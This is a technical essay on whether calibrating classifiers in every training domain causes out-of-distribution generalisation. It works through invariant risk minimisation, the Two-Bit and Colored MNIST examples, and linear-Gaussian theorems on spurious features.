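# Does calibration across domains cause out-of-distribution generalisation? Mechanisms and evidence

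## Calibration, domains and spurious features

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as chest X-rays into "ill" and "not ill". Most classifiers also output a probability with each decision, and these probabilities are often less reliable in settings that didn't supply the training data. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two hospitals. Among patients to whom the classifier assigns a 0.9 probability of illness, 85% are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other. If both hospitals contribute the same number of these patients, 90% of the combined group is ill, so the classifier appears well calibrated. But the difference between the hospitals suggests that the features the classifier relies on have an unstable relation to illness, and in a third hospital the rate could be much further from 90%.

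Wald and colleagues turn this suspicion into a method by calibrating the classifier in every hospital that supplied data, which should make it hold up better in hospitals that supplied none. In their experiments it mostly did, but the reason is less clear. In *On calibration and out-of-domain generalization*, a talk on the same work, co-author Shalit (2022) listed "Is calibration a red herring here?" among the open questions.

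### Calibration and its measurement

Write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the label (1 for ill, 0 for not ill) and $f(X)$ for the probability of label 1 that the classifier outputs. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value $\alpha$ that it outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha]=\alpha .$$

That is, among the inputs that get probability $\alpha$, a fraction $\alpha$ are positive. The classifier's confidence on an input is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts, which is the larger of $f(X)$ and $1-f(X)$.

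A domain (many papers say "environment") is one source of data with its own distribution of inputs and labels, such as one hospital. Developers have data from the training domains and none from the test domains, and accuracy in the test domains goes by the name of out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Multi-domain calibration is the condition above, imposed separately in each training domain $e$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha,\ E=e]=\alpha .$$

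Calibration in every domain is stricter than calibration on the pooled data, as the two hospitals show. Wald and colleagues note that a classifier calibrated in several domains is also calibrated in any mixture of them, so it would stay calibrated at a new hospital whose patients were a blend of the old hospitals' patients. Multicalibration, a related idea, requires calibration on every member of a family of overlapping groups or reweightings of the data, and has a similar benefit. According to *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), good calibration on the whole population guarantees nothing once the mix of examples changes, but calibration on many subpopulations does help under such reweighting. The hard case is a test domain that no blend of the training domains could produce.

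The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the examples into $B$ bins by the classifier's output and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr| ,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ examples fall in bin $b$, $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is the average confidence there and $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the share of correct predictions. Wald and colleagues use ten bins of equal width. For the patients at 0.9, the gap is 0.05 in each hospital and zero in the pooled data, so anyone interested in multi-domain calibration has to compute the ECE per domain and then average. The number is only an estimate, and a crude one. *Measuring multi-calibration* describes the ECE as inherently limited when the data are a finite sample.

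A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If 30% of patients are ill, a program that outputs 0.3 for everybody is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell ill patients from healthy ones. It even has perfect multi-domain calibration if the share of ill patients is the same in every hospital, though no constant predictor does if the share varies. It lacks sharpness, which is the forecasters' word for how well the probabilities separate the cases.

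Something very like the constant predictor turns up in practice. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) saved 51 snapshots of a neural network in each training run and tested a rule that picks the snapshot with the lowest ECE on held-out data from the training domains. On OfficeHome, an image benchmark with four domains, this rule picked the network from before the first training step in 94.4% of runs, and accuracy in the unseen domain was 2.55%. Presumably the untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over the many classes, so its confidence is very low and roughly matches its accuracy. Any claim that calibration helps OOD accuracy must therefore be about calibration combined with some requirement for accuracy.

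### Stable and spurious features

A stable feature has the same relation to the label in all domains, while a spurious feature's relation to the label changes between domains. In Wald and colleagues' lung cancer example, how a tumour appears on an X-ray does not vary by hospital, but the marks that technicians put on the film do. Shalit gives the real example of deep-learning COVID-19 detectors whose performance fell sharply across hospitals, and which often relied on features outside the lungs, such as the markers that show left and right.

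To study the problem, researchers build datasets with a known spurious feature. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) made Colored MNIST from a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. Colour agrees with the final label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains, but much worse in the test domain. No mixture of the training domains would give 10% agreement, so this is the hard kind of test domain.

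Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, strip this down to the Two-Bit problem, where the image disappears and only two bits remain. With the label $Y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with even odds,

$$X_1 = Y\cdot \mathrm{Rad}(0.25),\qquad X_2 = Y\cdot \mathrm{Rad}(\beta_e),$$

where $\mathrm{Rad}(\delta)$ is $-1$ with probability $\delta$ and $+1$ otherwise. The first bit stands for shape and the second for colour, with $\beta_e$ equal to 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test. Everything about this problem can be worked out by hand. The table gives the probability that the label is $+1$, for equal amounts of data from the two training domains.

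| Known about the input | Pooled training data | Colour agrees 90% | Colour agrees 80% | Test: colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is $+1$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Colour is $+1$ | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Both are $+1$ | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Shape is $+1$, colour is $-1$ | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.96 |

The last two rows reproduce the two hospitals. A classifier that makes the best use of both bits on the pooled data outputs 0.94 when both are positive. This is slightly too low in one training domain, slightly too high in the other, and far off in the test domain. A classifier that uses only shape, and outputs 0.75 or 0.25 accordingly, is calibrated in every domain.

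### Ordinary training and invariant training

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Let $R^e(f)$ be the average loss of $f$ in domain $e$, where the loss is a penalty for each prediction that grows as the prediction gets worse. ERM solves

$$\min_f \sum_{e} R^e(f),$$

which is to say that it looks for the lowest average loss on the pooled data and ignores which domain an example came from. In the Two-Bit problem ERM learns the pooled column of the table. Its decisions follow colour, so it is wrong 90% of the time at test.

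The alternative is to look for an invariant predictor, one for which a given output goes with the same expected label in every domain:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha,\ E=e]=\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha,\ E=e'] .$$

Multi-domain calibration requires this invariance and also requires each output to match the true rate of positive cases. If 80% of the cases scored 0.9 were positive in both hospitals, the predictor would be invariant but not calibrated, and relabelling 0.9 as 0.8 would fix it.

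Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, builds the condition into training. It splits the predictor into features $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that acts on them, and solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for all } e .$$

The constraint requires features for which the same classifier is optimal in every domain. In the Two-Bit problem, colour violates it because the best classifier on colour outputs 0.9 in one training domain and 0.8 in the other. Shape satisfies it, and so does an empty set of features, which gives the constant predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this solution is invariant but predicts poorly. Kamath and colleagues prove that for squared and logistic loss, the IRM constraint on $\Phi$ holds exactly when the expected label given $\Phi(X)$ is the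 same in every domain, so for these losses it is equivalent to the definition of an invariant predictor.

Solving IRM exactly is hard, since every step of the outer search contains a complete inner search. The practical approximation, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\|^2 .$$

The penalty measures how much multiplying all the outputs by a number slightly different from 1 would change the loss in each domain, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. On Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues report that ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% at test, while IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only greyscale images reached 73.0% at test, and no invariant predictor can exceed 75%. The IRMv1 figure somewhat overstates the method's performance because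 Arjovsky and colleagues used test accuracy to help choose its settings, as Kamath and colleagues point out.

### Two things called matching

People sometimes describe multi-domain calibration as matching confidences across domains, but this phrase is ambiguous. It can mean that the distribution of $f(X)$ is the same in every domain, so that, for example, a fifth of the patients in each hospital get an output above 0.9. It can also mean that, among cases given the same output, the outcome occurs equally often in every domain. Only the second meaning concerns calibration.

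Neither property implies the other. In the Two-Bit problem half the inputs have each colour in every domain, because the labels split evenly. A classifier that outputs 0.85 for one colour and 0.15 for the other therefore has exactly the same distribution of outputs in all three domains, test included. Yet its 0.85 is true 90% of the time in one, 80% in another and 10% at test. For the converse, take a case from Arjovsky and colleagues in which half the examples are positive in one domain and 90% in another. A classifier that never errs is calibrated in both, and its outputs have very different distributions. Force those distributions to match, with half the predictions positive in each domain, and accuracy in the lopsided domain cannot exceed 60%. (The paper prints 20%, which appears to be a slip: half the predictions can be correct positives, and a further tenth correct negatives.)

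Distribution-matching methods are common in domain adaptation, where developers have unlabelled data from the target domain. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested several on benchmarks with spurious correlations and found that some did worse than ERM. It explains that such methods often align attributes like background or colour across domains instead of the features that matter. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of cross-domain object detection, observes that calibration can also get worse while feature alignment succeeds. Success or failure at matching distributions is therefore poor evidence about multi-domain calibration.

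### Two senses of "spurious"

A second ambiguity, in the term "spurious correlation", matters more because much of the dispute over calibration depends on it. Wald and colleagues define the term statistically. A representation of the input, which may be just the output $f(X)$, contains a spurious correlation if the label $Y$ still depends on the domain $E$ given the representation, written $Y \not\perp E \mid f(X)$. In the hospital example, a doctor who knows the output is 0.9 can still improve the forecast by learning which hospital the patient is in.

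The other sense is functional. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the kind of test in which one edits an input and watches the output. Swap "Adam Sandler" for "Hugh Grant" in a film review, and a program that predicts the star rating should not budge. Let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been had some irrelevant attribute $Z$ taken the value $z$, with all else the same. The predictor is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

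$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$. Spurious dependence is the failure of this condition for a spurious feature: the output moves when the feature changes and everything else stays put.

For a binary label, multi-domain calibration rules out statistical spuriousness across the training domains almost by definition. If 90% of the patients scored 0.9 have a positive label in every training hospital, then knowing the hospital adds no information about those patients' labels. Calibration does not rule out functional spuriousness. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training domains. A classifier that outputs 0.9 or 0.1 based on colour alone is then calibrated in both, but its output still changes when a digit is recoloured. If colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other, that classifier would be miscalibrated in the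 second. Whether such differences between domains expose every classifier with a spurious dependence has to be settled by proof or experiment.

Wald and colleagues move from one sense to the other in their supplement, using a causal graph. They write that if a spurious feature feeds into the representation, independence of label and domain "does not hold in general". A classifier with that independence has therefore probably dropped its spurious features. The strength of this inference depends on how often independence holds even when a spurious feature feeds into the representation.

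A model can also fail multi-domain calibration without depending on a spurious feature. For example, a model might use only the tumour's appearance and ignore whether the patient smokes. The same appearance is then stronger evidence of cancer in a hospital with many smokers, so the label depends on the hospital even though the model does not use technicians' marks. Shalit lists omitting a causal feature in this way as a source of spurious correlation in the statistical sense.

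Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, found the same two-way gap between features and true labels. Whether a word predicts the label doesn't determine whether changing the word would change the label. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, although replacing it with "sushi" would leave the sentiment unchanged. And if writers use "is" and "isn't" equally often in praise and in complaint, neither word predicts sentiment by itself, although swapping them reverses the meaning. Veitch and colleagues show a similar limit for predictors. They derive independence conditions that can be tested in observational data and show that these are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. They call this shortfall a fundamental restriction of observational data, the same kind of data from which calibration error is measured.

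### What "cause" means here, and three answers

The claim that multi-domain calibration causes OOD generalisation means that changing calibration alone would change a model's dependence on spurious features. Post-hoc recalibration passes a finished model's outputs through an increasing function. If that function is strictly increasing, outputs that varied with a spurious feature such as colour still vary with it afterwards. The remaining question is whether requiring calibration in every domain during training produces a classifier that depends less on spurious features than one trained without that requirement, given the same data, architecture and degree of overfitting.

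Wald and colleagues give the most direct argument that calibration across domains causes out-of-distribution generalisation. With enough sufficiently different training domains, a classifier that uses a spurious feature cannot be calibrated in all of them, so requiring calibration in every domain rules out using the feature. Another view is that multi-domain calibration only measures an invariance that other parts of training produced, so improving calibration alone would not help the classifier generalise. Calibration and robustness might also both result from a third factor, such as less overfitting, without being directly connected. Wald and colleagues found that among networks trained on Colored MNIST, those with lower calibration error in the training domains tended to have higher test accuracy, but we would expect this correlation under all three views.

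## The view that calibration across domains removes spurious dependence

The argument that calibration causes OOD generalisation relies more on proofs than on experiments. Wald and colleagues assume that domains differ in a particular way and show that calibration in every training domain is then nearly equivalent to invariance across those domains. They also prove, for two families of linear models, that a predictor calibrated in enough domains puts no weight on spurious features.

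### The assumed causal graph

Wald and colleagues divide the input into features of three kinds. Causal features $X_c$ influence the label, as smoking influences lung cancer. The other two kinds are consequences of the label. Some of these, $X_{ns}$, respond to the label in the same way everywhere, like the infections that cancer patients show on a chest X-ray. The spurious ones, $X_{sp}$, respond to the domain as well, like technicians' marks. (A hospital might X-ray its sickest patients on a separate machine that leaves its own mark.) With arrows for direct influence and $E$ for the domain, the graph is

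$$E \to X_c \to Y \to X_{sp} \leftarrow E,\qquad Y \to X_{ns}.$$

The graph has no arrow from $E$ to $Y$, so patients with the same causal features must be equally likely to be ill in every hospital, though hospitals may differ in how many of their patients smoke. If the hospital affected illness directly, the relation between features and illness in a new hospital could be anything, and data from the old hospitals would not help predict it.

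The graph also excludes hidden variables. Suppose that air pollution, which nobody recorded, causes some of the cancers and varies between the hospitals' neighbourhoods. Patients with identical records would then have different risks in different hospitals, so a classifier could be miscalibrated even without using the technicians' marks, just as one that ignores smoking can be.

Under these assumptions, the label is independent of the domain given $X_c$ and $X_{ns}$. Conditioning on $X_{sp}$ as well breaks this independence, because a mark on the film has two causes, the patient's illness and the hospital's habits. A mark is weak evidence of illness in a hospital that marks nearly every film, but strong evidence in one that marks only the films of very sick patients. Judging how strongly a mark indicates illness therefore requires knowing the hospital. In causal-graph theory, a variable with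 two such causes is called a collider.

Wald and colleagues don't assume that anyone knows in advance which features are spurious, so they need a condition they can check on the classifier's output alone.

### Lemma 1: from invariance to calibration and back

They prove in Lemma 1 that a classifier calibrated in every training domain is an invariant predictor across those domains. Conversely, if $f$ is an invariant predictor, there is a function $g$ such that $g(f(X))$ is calibrated in every training domain and has a mean squared error no larger than that of $f$ in each.

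That calibration implies invariance follows directly from the definitions, since multi-domain calibration is invariance plus the demand that each output match the true rate.

For the other direction, let $g(\alpha)$ be the share of positive labels among inputs with output $\alpha$. Invariance guarantees that this share doesn't depend on the domain, so a single function $g$ serves all of them. Now collect all the inputs in domain $e$ for which $g(f(X))=\beta$. They may come from several different values of $f$, but each of those values goes with a positive share of $\beta$, so the whole collection has a positive share of $\beta$ too. Hence $g(f(X))$ is calibrated in domain $e$. As for the error, the average of a set of labels is the constant that predicts them with the smallest squared error, and $g$ replaces each output by exactly that average. Written out,

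$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f)^2\mid e\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-g(f))^2\mid e\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(f)-f)^2\mid e\bigr],$$

and the last term cannot be negative.

The function $g$ need not be increasing, and it may map different outputs to the same value. It can therefore erase a distinction that the classifier made, which a strictly increasing recalibration cannot do.

The lemma is appealing in practice because calibration is an old subject with many tools for measuring and improving it. Calibration also doesn't depend on the choice of loss. Wald and colleagues note in Shalit's talk that IRM, by contrast, yields an invariant classifier only with the logistic or squared loss. But the lemma concerns only the classifier's output in the training domains, and it leaves open whether a classifier that uses a spurious feature could still satisfy the condition.

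### Every possible classifier on two bits

One can answer that question for the Two-Bit problem by checking every case. In the original training domains, colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time. A classifier sorts the four possible inputs into groups that share an output, and there are 15 ways to do this. Calibration then determines each group's output, which must equal the group's share of positive labels, and that share must be the same in both domains.

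Any grouping that leaves a cell on its own fails, because every cell's true rate differs between the two domains and no single output can match both rates. The cell where both bits are positive, for example, has a true rate of 0.96 in one domain and 0.92 in the other. This rules out 11 groupings and leaves four.

| Cells that share an output | Number of groupings | Positive share, colour agrees 90% | Positive share, colour agrees 80% | Calibrated in both domains? |
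|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one cell is alone | 11 | Differs for that cell | Differs for that cell | No |
| Same colour | 1 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.80 and 0.20 | No |
| Same shape | 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 | Yes |
| Shape and colour match, or don't | 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | Only with output 0.5 for both |
| All four cells | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |

The diagonal grouping, which separates inputs whose two bits match from inputs whose bits differ, is the exception. A classifier that outputs 0.9 for matching bits and 0.1 for differing bits is invariant, since half the labels are positive in both groups in both domains. It still depends spuriously on colour, because recolouring the digit changes its output. Calibration removes this dependence by requiring both outputs to be 0.5. The function $g$ of Lemma 1 therefore merges the two outputs, which leaves a constant classifier.

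Only the shape classifier and the constant are exactly calibrated in both domains, and ordinary training loss is enough to choose between them. With labels 0 and 1, the shape classifier has a mean squared error of 0.1875 and the constant has 0.25. So in this problem, a learner that picks the most accurate classifier among those exactly calibrated in both domains ignores colour, and therefore stays calibrated at test.

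The same result holds for values other than 90% and 80%. Kamath and colleagues, who did this enumeration for exact IRM, prove that any two training domains with different reliabilities of colour leave the same survivors as the whole family of domains. They also prove a much broader version. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and the probabilities in each domain are an analytic function of some parameters, so their behaviour over any small range determines it everywhere. Then almost any two domains have the same invariant predictors as the entire family. This is because finitely many inputs form finitely many groups, and each group's average label is either constant across the family or different in almost any two domains.

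The smoothness assumption is essential, as Kamath and colleagues show with a family of Two-Bit domains in which only colour's reliability changes at first, and then only shape's. If all the training domains come from the first part of the family, shape looks stable even with infinitely many of them, but its reliability changes in later domains. The finite input space also matters, because for infinite spaces their proof needs a continuum of training domains, and they don't know whether finitely many would be enough. Digital images are a finite set, but the theorem requires the exact average label of every group of images, which no dataset could provide.

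Even when the training domains reveal every invariance, the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss may be a poor choice. Kamath and colleagues describe a problem with two features. Each feature yields a predictor with the right conditional averages in all domains, but no invariant predictor can use both. The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every domain. The second predictor's loss ranges from below 0.47 to almost 0.5, the loss of a constant predictor. If the training domains are all ones where the second predictor's loss is below 0.47, training picks it.

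### How IRMv1 can keep colour

IRM in its exact form also eliminates colour from the Two-Bit problem, so the enumeration doesn't by itself favour calibration over IRM. The difference appears with IRMv1, the approximation that people can actually run. Kamath and colleagues write its output as $\varphi(X)=w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, on a scale from $-1$ to $+1$ like the label. With squared loss and a very large penalty weight, IRMv1 requires

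$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\varphi(X)-Y)\,\varphi(X)\mid E=e\bigr]=0$$

in each training domain. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that shape disagrees with the label, and put $a=1-2\alpha$ and $b_e=1-2\beta_e$. The requirement becomes

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2ab_e\,w_1w_2=a\,w_1+b_e\,w_2 .$$

Subtracting this equation for one domain from the equation for the other leaves $2a\,w_1w_2=w_2$. Either $w_2=0$, and the predictor ignores colour, or $w_1=1/(2a)$, which gives

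$$w_2=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{4a^2}} .$$

These additional solutions exist when $a^2>\tfrac12$, which means $\alpha$ is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. Kamath and colleagues credit this derivation to Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM. The original Colored MNIST has $\alpha=0.25$, which is in neither range, and IRMv1 finds the shape classifier there.

As an example inside the range, suppose shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and colour disagrees with it 20% of the time in one training domain and 25% in the other. The solution that uses colour has the lowest training loss, so IRMv1 selects it. Its outputs, converted to probabilities, compare with the true rates as follows.

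| Input | IRMv1 output | True rate, colour disagrees 20% | True rate, colour disagrees 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape $+1$, colour $+1$ | 0.978 | 0.973 | 0.964 |
| Shape $+1$, colour $-1$ | 0.647 | 0.692 | 0.750 |

The outputs are wrong in every cell of both domains, but they satisfy IRMv1's constraint because it imposes one equation per domain. In that equation, an output that is too extreme when the bits match can offset one that is too moderate when they differ. Calibration imposes a separate equation for each output value, so these errors cannot cancel.

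IRMv1 depends more on colour than ERM, the method it was meant to improve on. Changing the colour of a positive shape moves IRMv1's output by 0.33 and ERM's by 0.25. In a test domain where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, Kamath and colleagues calculate a loss of 0.38 for IRMv1, 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the shape classifier. Adding training domains doesn't help as long as colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) attributes the failure to the relaxation, which admits "invariant predictors" that violate the original IRM constraint and selects them when their training loss is lower.

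Wald and colleagues use a similar case in Shalit's talk, with logistic loss and a shape that disagrees with the label 5% of the time. They plot the classifiers with zero IRMv1 penalty and those with zero CLOvE, their training penalty for miscalibration. The best classifier with zero IRMv1 penalty uses colour, while the best with zero CLOvE does not. This is good evidence that calibration is the better formal target, but it concerns exact solutions and doesn't show whether a network reaches them in training.

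### Gaussian features and linear classifiers

Real inputs have more than four values, so one cannot list all the classifiers. Theorem 1 of Wald and colleagues handles continuous features by restricting how the data arise and what the classifier can compute. The label is 1 with the same probability $\eta$ in every domain. Given the label, the features are Gaussian:

$$X_{ns}\mid Y=y\sim\mathcal N\bigl((y-\tfrac12)\mu_{ns},\Sigma_{ns}\bigr),\qquad X_{sp}\mid Y=y\sim\mathcal N\bigl((y-\tfrac12)\mu_e,\Sigma_e\bigr).$$

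The mean and covariance of the stable features are the same in every domain, while those of the $d$ spurious features vary by domain and so carry the subscript $e$. The classifier computes a score $s=w_{ns}\cdot X_{ns}+w_{sp}\cdot X_{sp}$, adds a constant, and applies an invertible function, such as the logistic function, to get a probability. If $w_{sp}$ is not zero, the classifier's loss in a new domain can be arbitrarily high, because the new domain may reverse and magnify the spurious correlation.

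Within one domain and one class, the score is itself Gaussian. Its average in the positive class exceeds its average in the negative class by $m_e$, and its variance in each class is $v_e$, where

$$m_e=w_{ns}\cdot\mu_{ns}+w_{sp}\cdot\mu_e,\qquad v_e=w_{ns}^{\top}\Sigma_{ns}w_{ns}+w_{sp}^{\top}\Sigma_e w_{sp}.$$

Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of a positive label for an input with score $s$:

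$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid s,e)}{P(Y=0\mid s,e)}=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}+\frac{m_e}{v_e}\,s .$$

A classifier calibrated in every domain assigns each score a single probability that is correct in all of them, so the ratio $m_e/v_e$ must be the same number $t$ in every domain. If the ratio differs between the first hospital and the second, a score of 2 corresponds to a different probability in each. No recalibration function can fix this, because it maps each score to only one probability, so the weights must change. This is the strongest sense in which the theory supports a causal claim, since within this model the calibration requirement affects the features that the classifier uses.

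Substituting the formulas for $m_e$ and $v_e$ and moving everything about the stable features to one side gives

$$w_{sp}\cdot\bigl(\mu_e-t\,\Sigma_e w_{sp}\bigr)=c ,$$

where $c$ is the same in every domain. Each training domain contributes one such equation, with its own $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ but the same $w_{sp}$, $t$ and $c$.

With a single spurious feature of weight $w$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, the equation becomes $\mu_e=t\,w\,\sigma_e^2+c/w$. Each domain is then a point on a graph with $\sigma_e^2$ on the horizontal axis and $\mu_e$ on the vertical, and $w$ can differ from zero only if all the points lie on one sloping line. Such a line passes through almost any two points, so two domains may not be enough to force $w$ to zero. A third point will almost always lie off the line, and then $w$ must be zero.

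For $d$ spurious features, Wald and colleagues replace "not on one line" with a condition called general position. It requires that for every nonzero vector $x$ the vectors

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma_e x+\mu_e\\ 1\end{pmatrix},$$

one for each training domain, span all $d+1$ dimensions. Suppose now that $w_{sp}$ is not zero, and choose $x=-t\,w_{sp}$. (The ratio $t$ can't be zero, since the score would then be uninformative while the classifier's output still varied with it.) The calibration equations state that the vector $(w_{sp},-c)$ is perpendicular to every vector in the list. But the list spans the whole space, and only the zero vector is perpendicular to a whole space. So $w_{sp}$ is zero after all.

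The theorem requires more than $2d$ training domains. For one fixed $x$, $d+1$ domains would normally span the space, but the condition must hold for all $x$ at once, and a $d$-dimensional collection of vectors can contain many exceptions. With more than $2d$ domains, there are no exceptions outside a measure-zero set of means and covariances. A classifier calibrated on all the training domains then uses only stable features, so it is also calibrated in every unseen domain of this kind.

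A simpler noise structure lowers the number. If the spurious features are uncorrelated within each class and equally noisy, so that $\Sigma_e=\sigma_e^2 I$, the equation reads

$$w_{sp}\cdot\mu_e-\tau\,\sigma_e^2-c=0,\qquad \tau=t\,\lVert w_{sp}\rVert^2 .$$

This is linear in $d+2$ unknowns: the $d$ weights, $\tau$ and $c$. If $d+2$ domains give independent equations, every unknown must be zero. With ten spurious features, 12 training domains would then be enough, instead of 21. The general threshold is probably also higher than necessary, since the proof only uses vectors $x$ that are multiples of $w_{sp}$, while general position covers all vectors $x$.

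Under some other invariance conditions, the number of domains that suffices also depends on the number of spurious features. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) proves that in linear regression, if suitably weighted losses are equal across domains, the spurious weights are zero given more domains than spurious features, again assuming general position.

Having many training domains also does not guarantee general position. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), which studies the recovery of invariant features from Gaussian data, warns that some spurious directions can stay almost constant across domains even when every spurious coordinate varies widely. Suppose that the brightness of an X-ray and the size of the technician's mark both vary widely between hospitals, but always by the same amount. Their difference then does not vary between hospitals. A classifier can use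 that difference and stay calibrated in every training hospital, even if there are fifty of them, but it would fail at a new hospital where only the brightness changes.

The fixed $\eta$ is also a real restriction. If the share of ill patients varied between hospitals, the first term of the log-odds would vary too, and no classifier of this form could be calibrated in every hospital, even one that used only stable features. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to any of these classifiers.

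### Regression with causal features

Theorem 1 leaves out causal features. Wald and colleagues bring them in with Theorem 2, which concerns a numerical outcome instead of a class. In domain $e$,

$$X_c\sim\mathcal N(\mu^c_e,\Sigma^c_e),\qquad Y=w_c^{*}\cdot X_c+\xi,\qquad X_{sp}=Y\mu_e+\eta_e ,$$

where $\xi$ and $\eta_e$ are Gaussian noise and the variance of $\xi$ is the same in every domain. The distribution of the causal features shifts between domains, which statisticians call covariate shift, but the rule $w_c^{*}$ that turns them into an outcome does not. A regressor here outputs an estimated mean and variance for $Y$, and it is calibrated if both match the truth among inputs that get the same output.

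The theorem states that a linear regressor calibrated in $k$ training domains must have exactly the weights $w_c^{*}$ on the causal features and zero on the spurious ones, provided that the domains are not degenerate and

$$k>\max\{d_c+2,\ d_{sp}\},$$

where $d_c$ and $d_{sp}$ are the numbers of causal and spurious features. With five causal and ten spurious features, 11 domains are enough. The two requirements don't add up, because the same domains serve for both.

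Much of the result follows from averages alone. A calibrated regressor's average prediction must equal the average outcome in every domain. If it uses only causal features, with weights $w_c$, then $(w_c-w_c^{*})\cdot\mu^c_e=0$ for each $e$. When the averages $\mu^c_e$ point in enough different directions, the only solution is $w_c=w_c^{*}$. If the causal features have their correct weights and the spurious features have weights $w_{sp}$, the average prediction is off by $w_{sp}\cdot\mu_e$ times the average outcome. Calibration therefore requires $w_{sp}\cdot\mu_e=0$ in every domain where the average outcome is not zero, and if those domains are varied enough, $w_{sp}$ must be zero. A full proof also has to rule out errors in the two sets of weights that cancel each other.

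Under Theorem 2, calibration across shifting populations therefore requires the regressor to use the causal features as well as drop the spurious ones. Theorem 1 does not require this, because a constant classifier is calibrated in every domain in its setting, and accuracy has to come from a separate requirement. In the setting of Theorem 2, a constant is no longer calibrated in every domain once the average outcome varies between domains, and neither is a regressor that omits a relevant causal feature.

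### How far the proofs reach

The first theorem omits causal features from the causal graph, and the second omits stable consequences of the label. Both assume linear predictors and Gaussian data. Deep networks can combine features non-linearly, so they have many more ways to satisfy the same calibration equations. In Shalit's talk, Wald and colleagues say that extending the results is "not trivial for non-linear models" and list those models among the open questions, along with the number of training domains, unobserved confounders and overparameterised models.

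Both theorems also assume exact calibration on each domain's true distribution, as if the data were infinite. Wald and colleagues do not bound how much spurious weight can remain when calibration is approximate. They suggest that recent results on the sample complexity of multicalibration (how many examples it requires) might help with a finite-sample analysis. They present the linear-Gaussian results as motivation, and they mostly test their methods on deep networks trained on finite datasets, to which neither theorem applies.

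## The view that calibration across domains only measures invariance

Relabelling the outputs of an invariant classifier is enough to calibrate it in every training domain. A sceptic can use this near-equivalence to argue against the claim that calibration causes out-of-distribution generalisation. If calibration is little more than invariance of the output, it describes the finished classifier, and the classifier's data, architecture or training penalty must have made it invariant.

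A classifier for the Two-Bit problem that uses only shape but outputs 0.95 and 0.05 is right 75% of the time in every domain, including the test domain, and has a calibration error of 0.20 in each. Changing the outputs to 0.75 and 0.25 removes the calibration error without changing any decisions. Calibration can also improve when nobody trains for it. If a developer recolours the training images at random so that colour no longer predicts the label, an ordinary network has no reason to use colour. If it doesn't overfit, its outputs will be close to 0.75 and 0.25 and roughly calibrated in every domain. The recolouring explains the test accuracy, and the low calibration error is only a sign that the recolouring worked.

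A defender of the causal view can accept all of this. A training penalty on miscalibration also penalises lack of invariance, so it may well make a network rely less on colour. The two sides disagree about whether calibration contributes anything that other ways of achieving invariance would not.

### Domains as groups

The equivalence in its most general form comes from Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*. They start from multicalibration, which requires

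$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(X))\,h(X)\mid f(X)\bigr]=0$$

for every function $h$ in a chosen family. If $h$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, the equation demands calibration among women. Other functions reweight the data, so that a patient with $h(X)=2$ counts twice.

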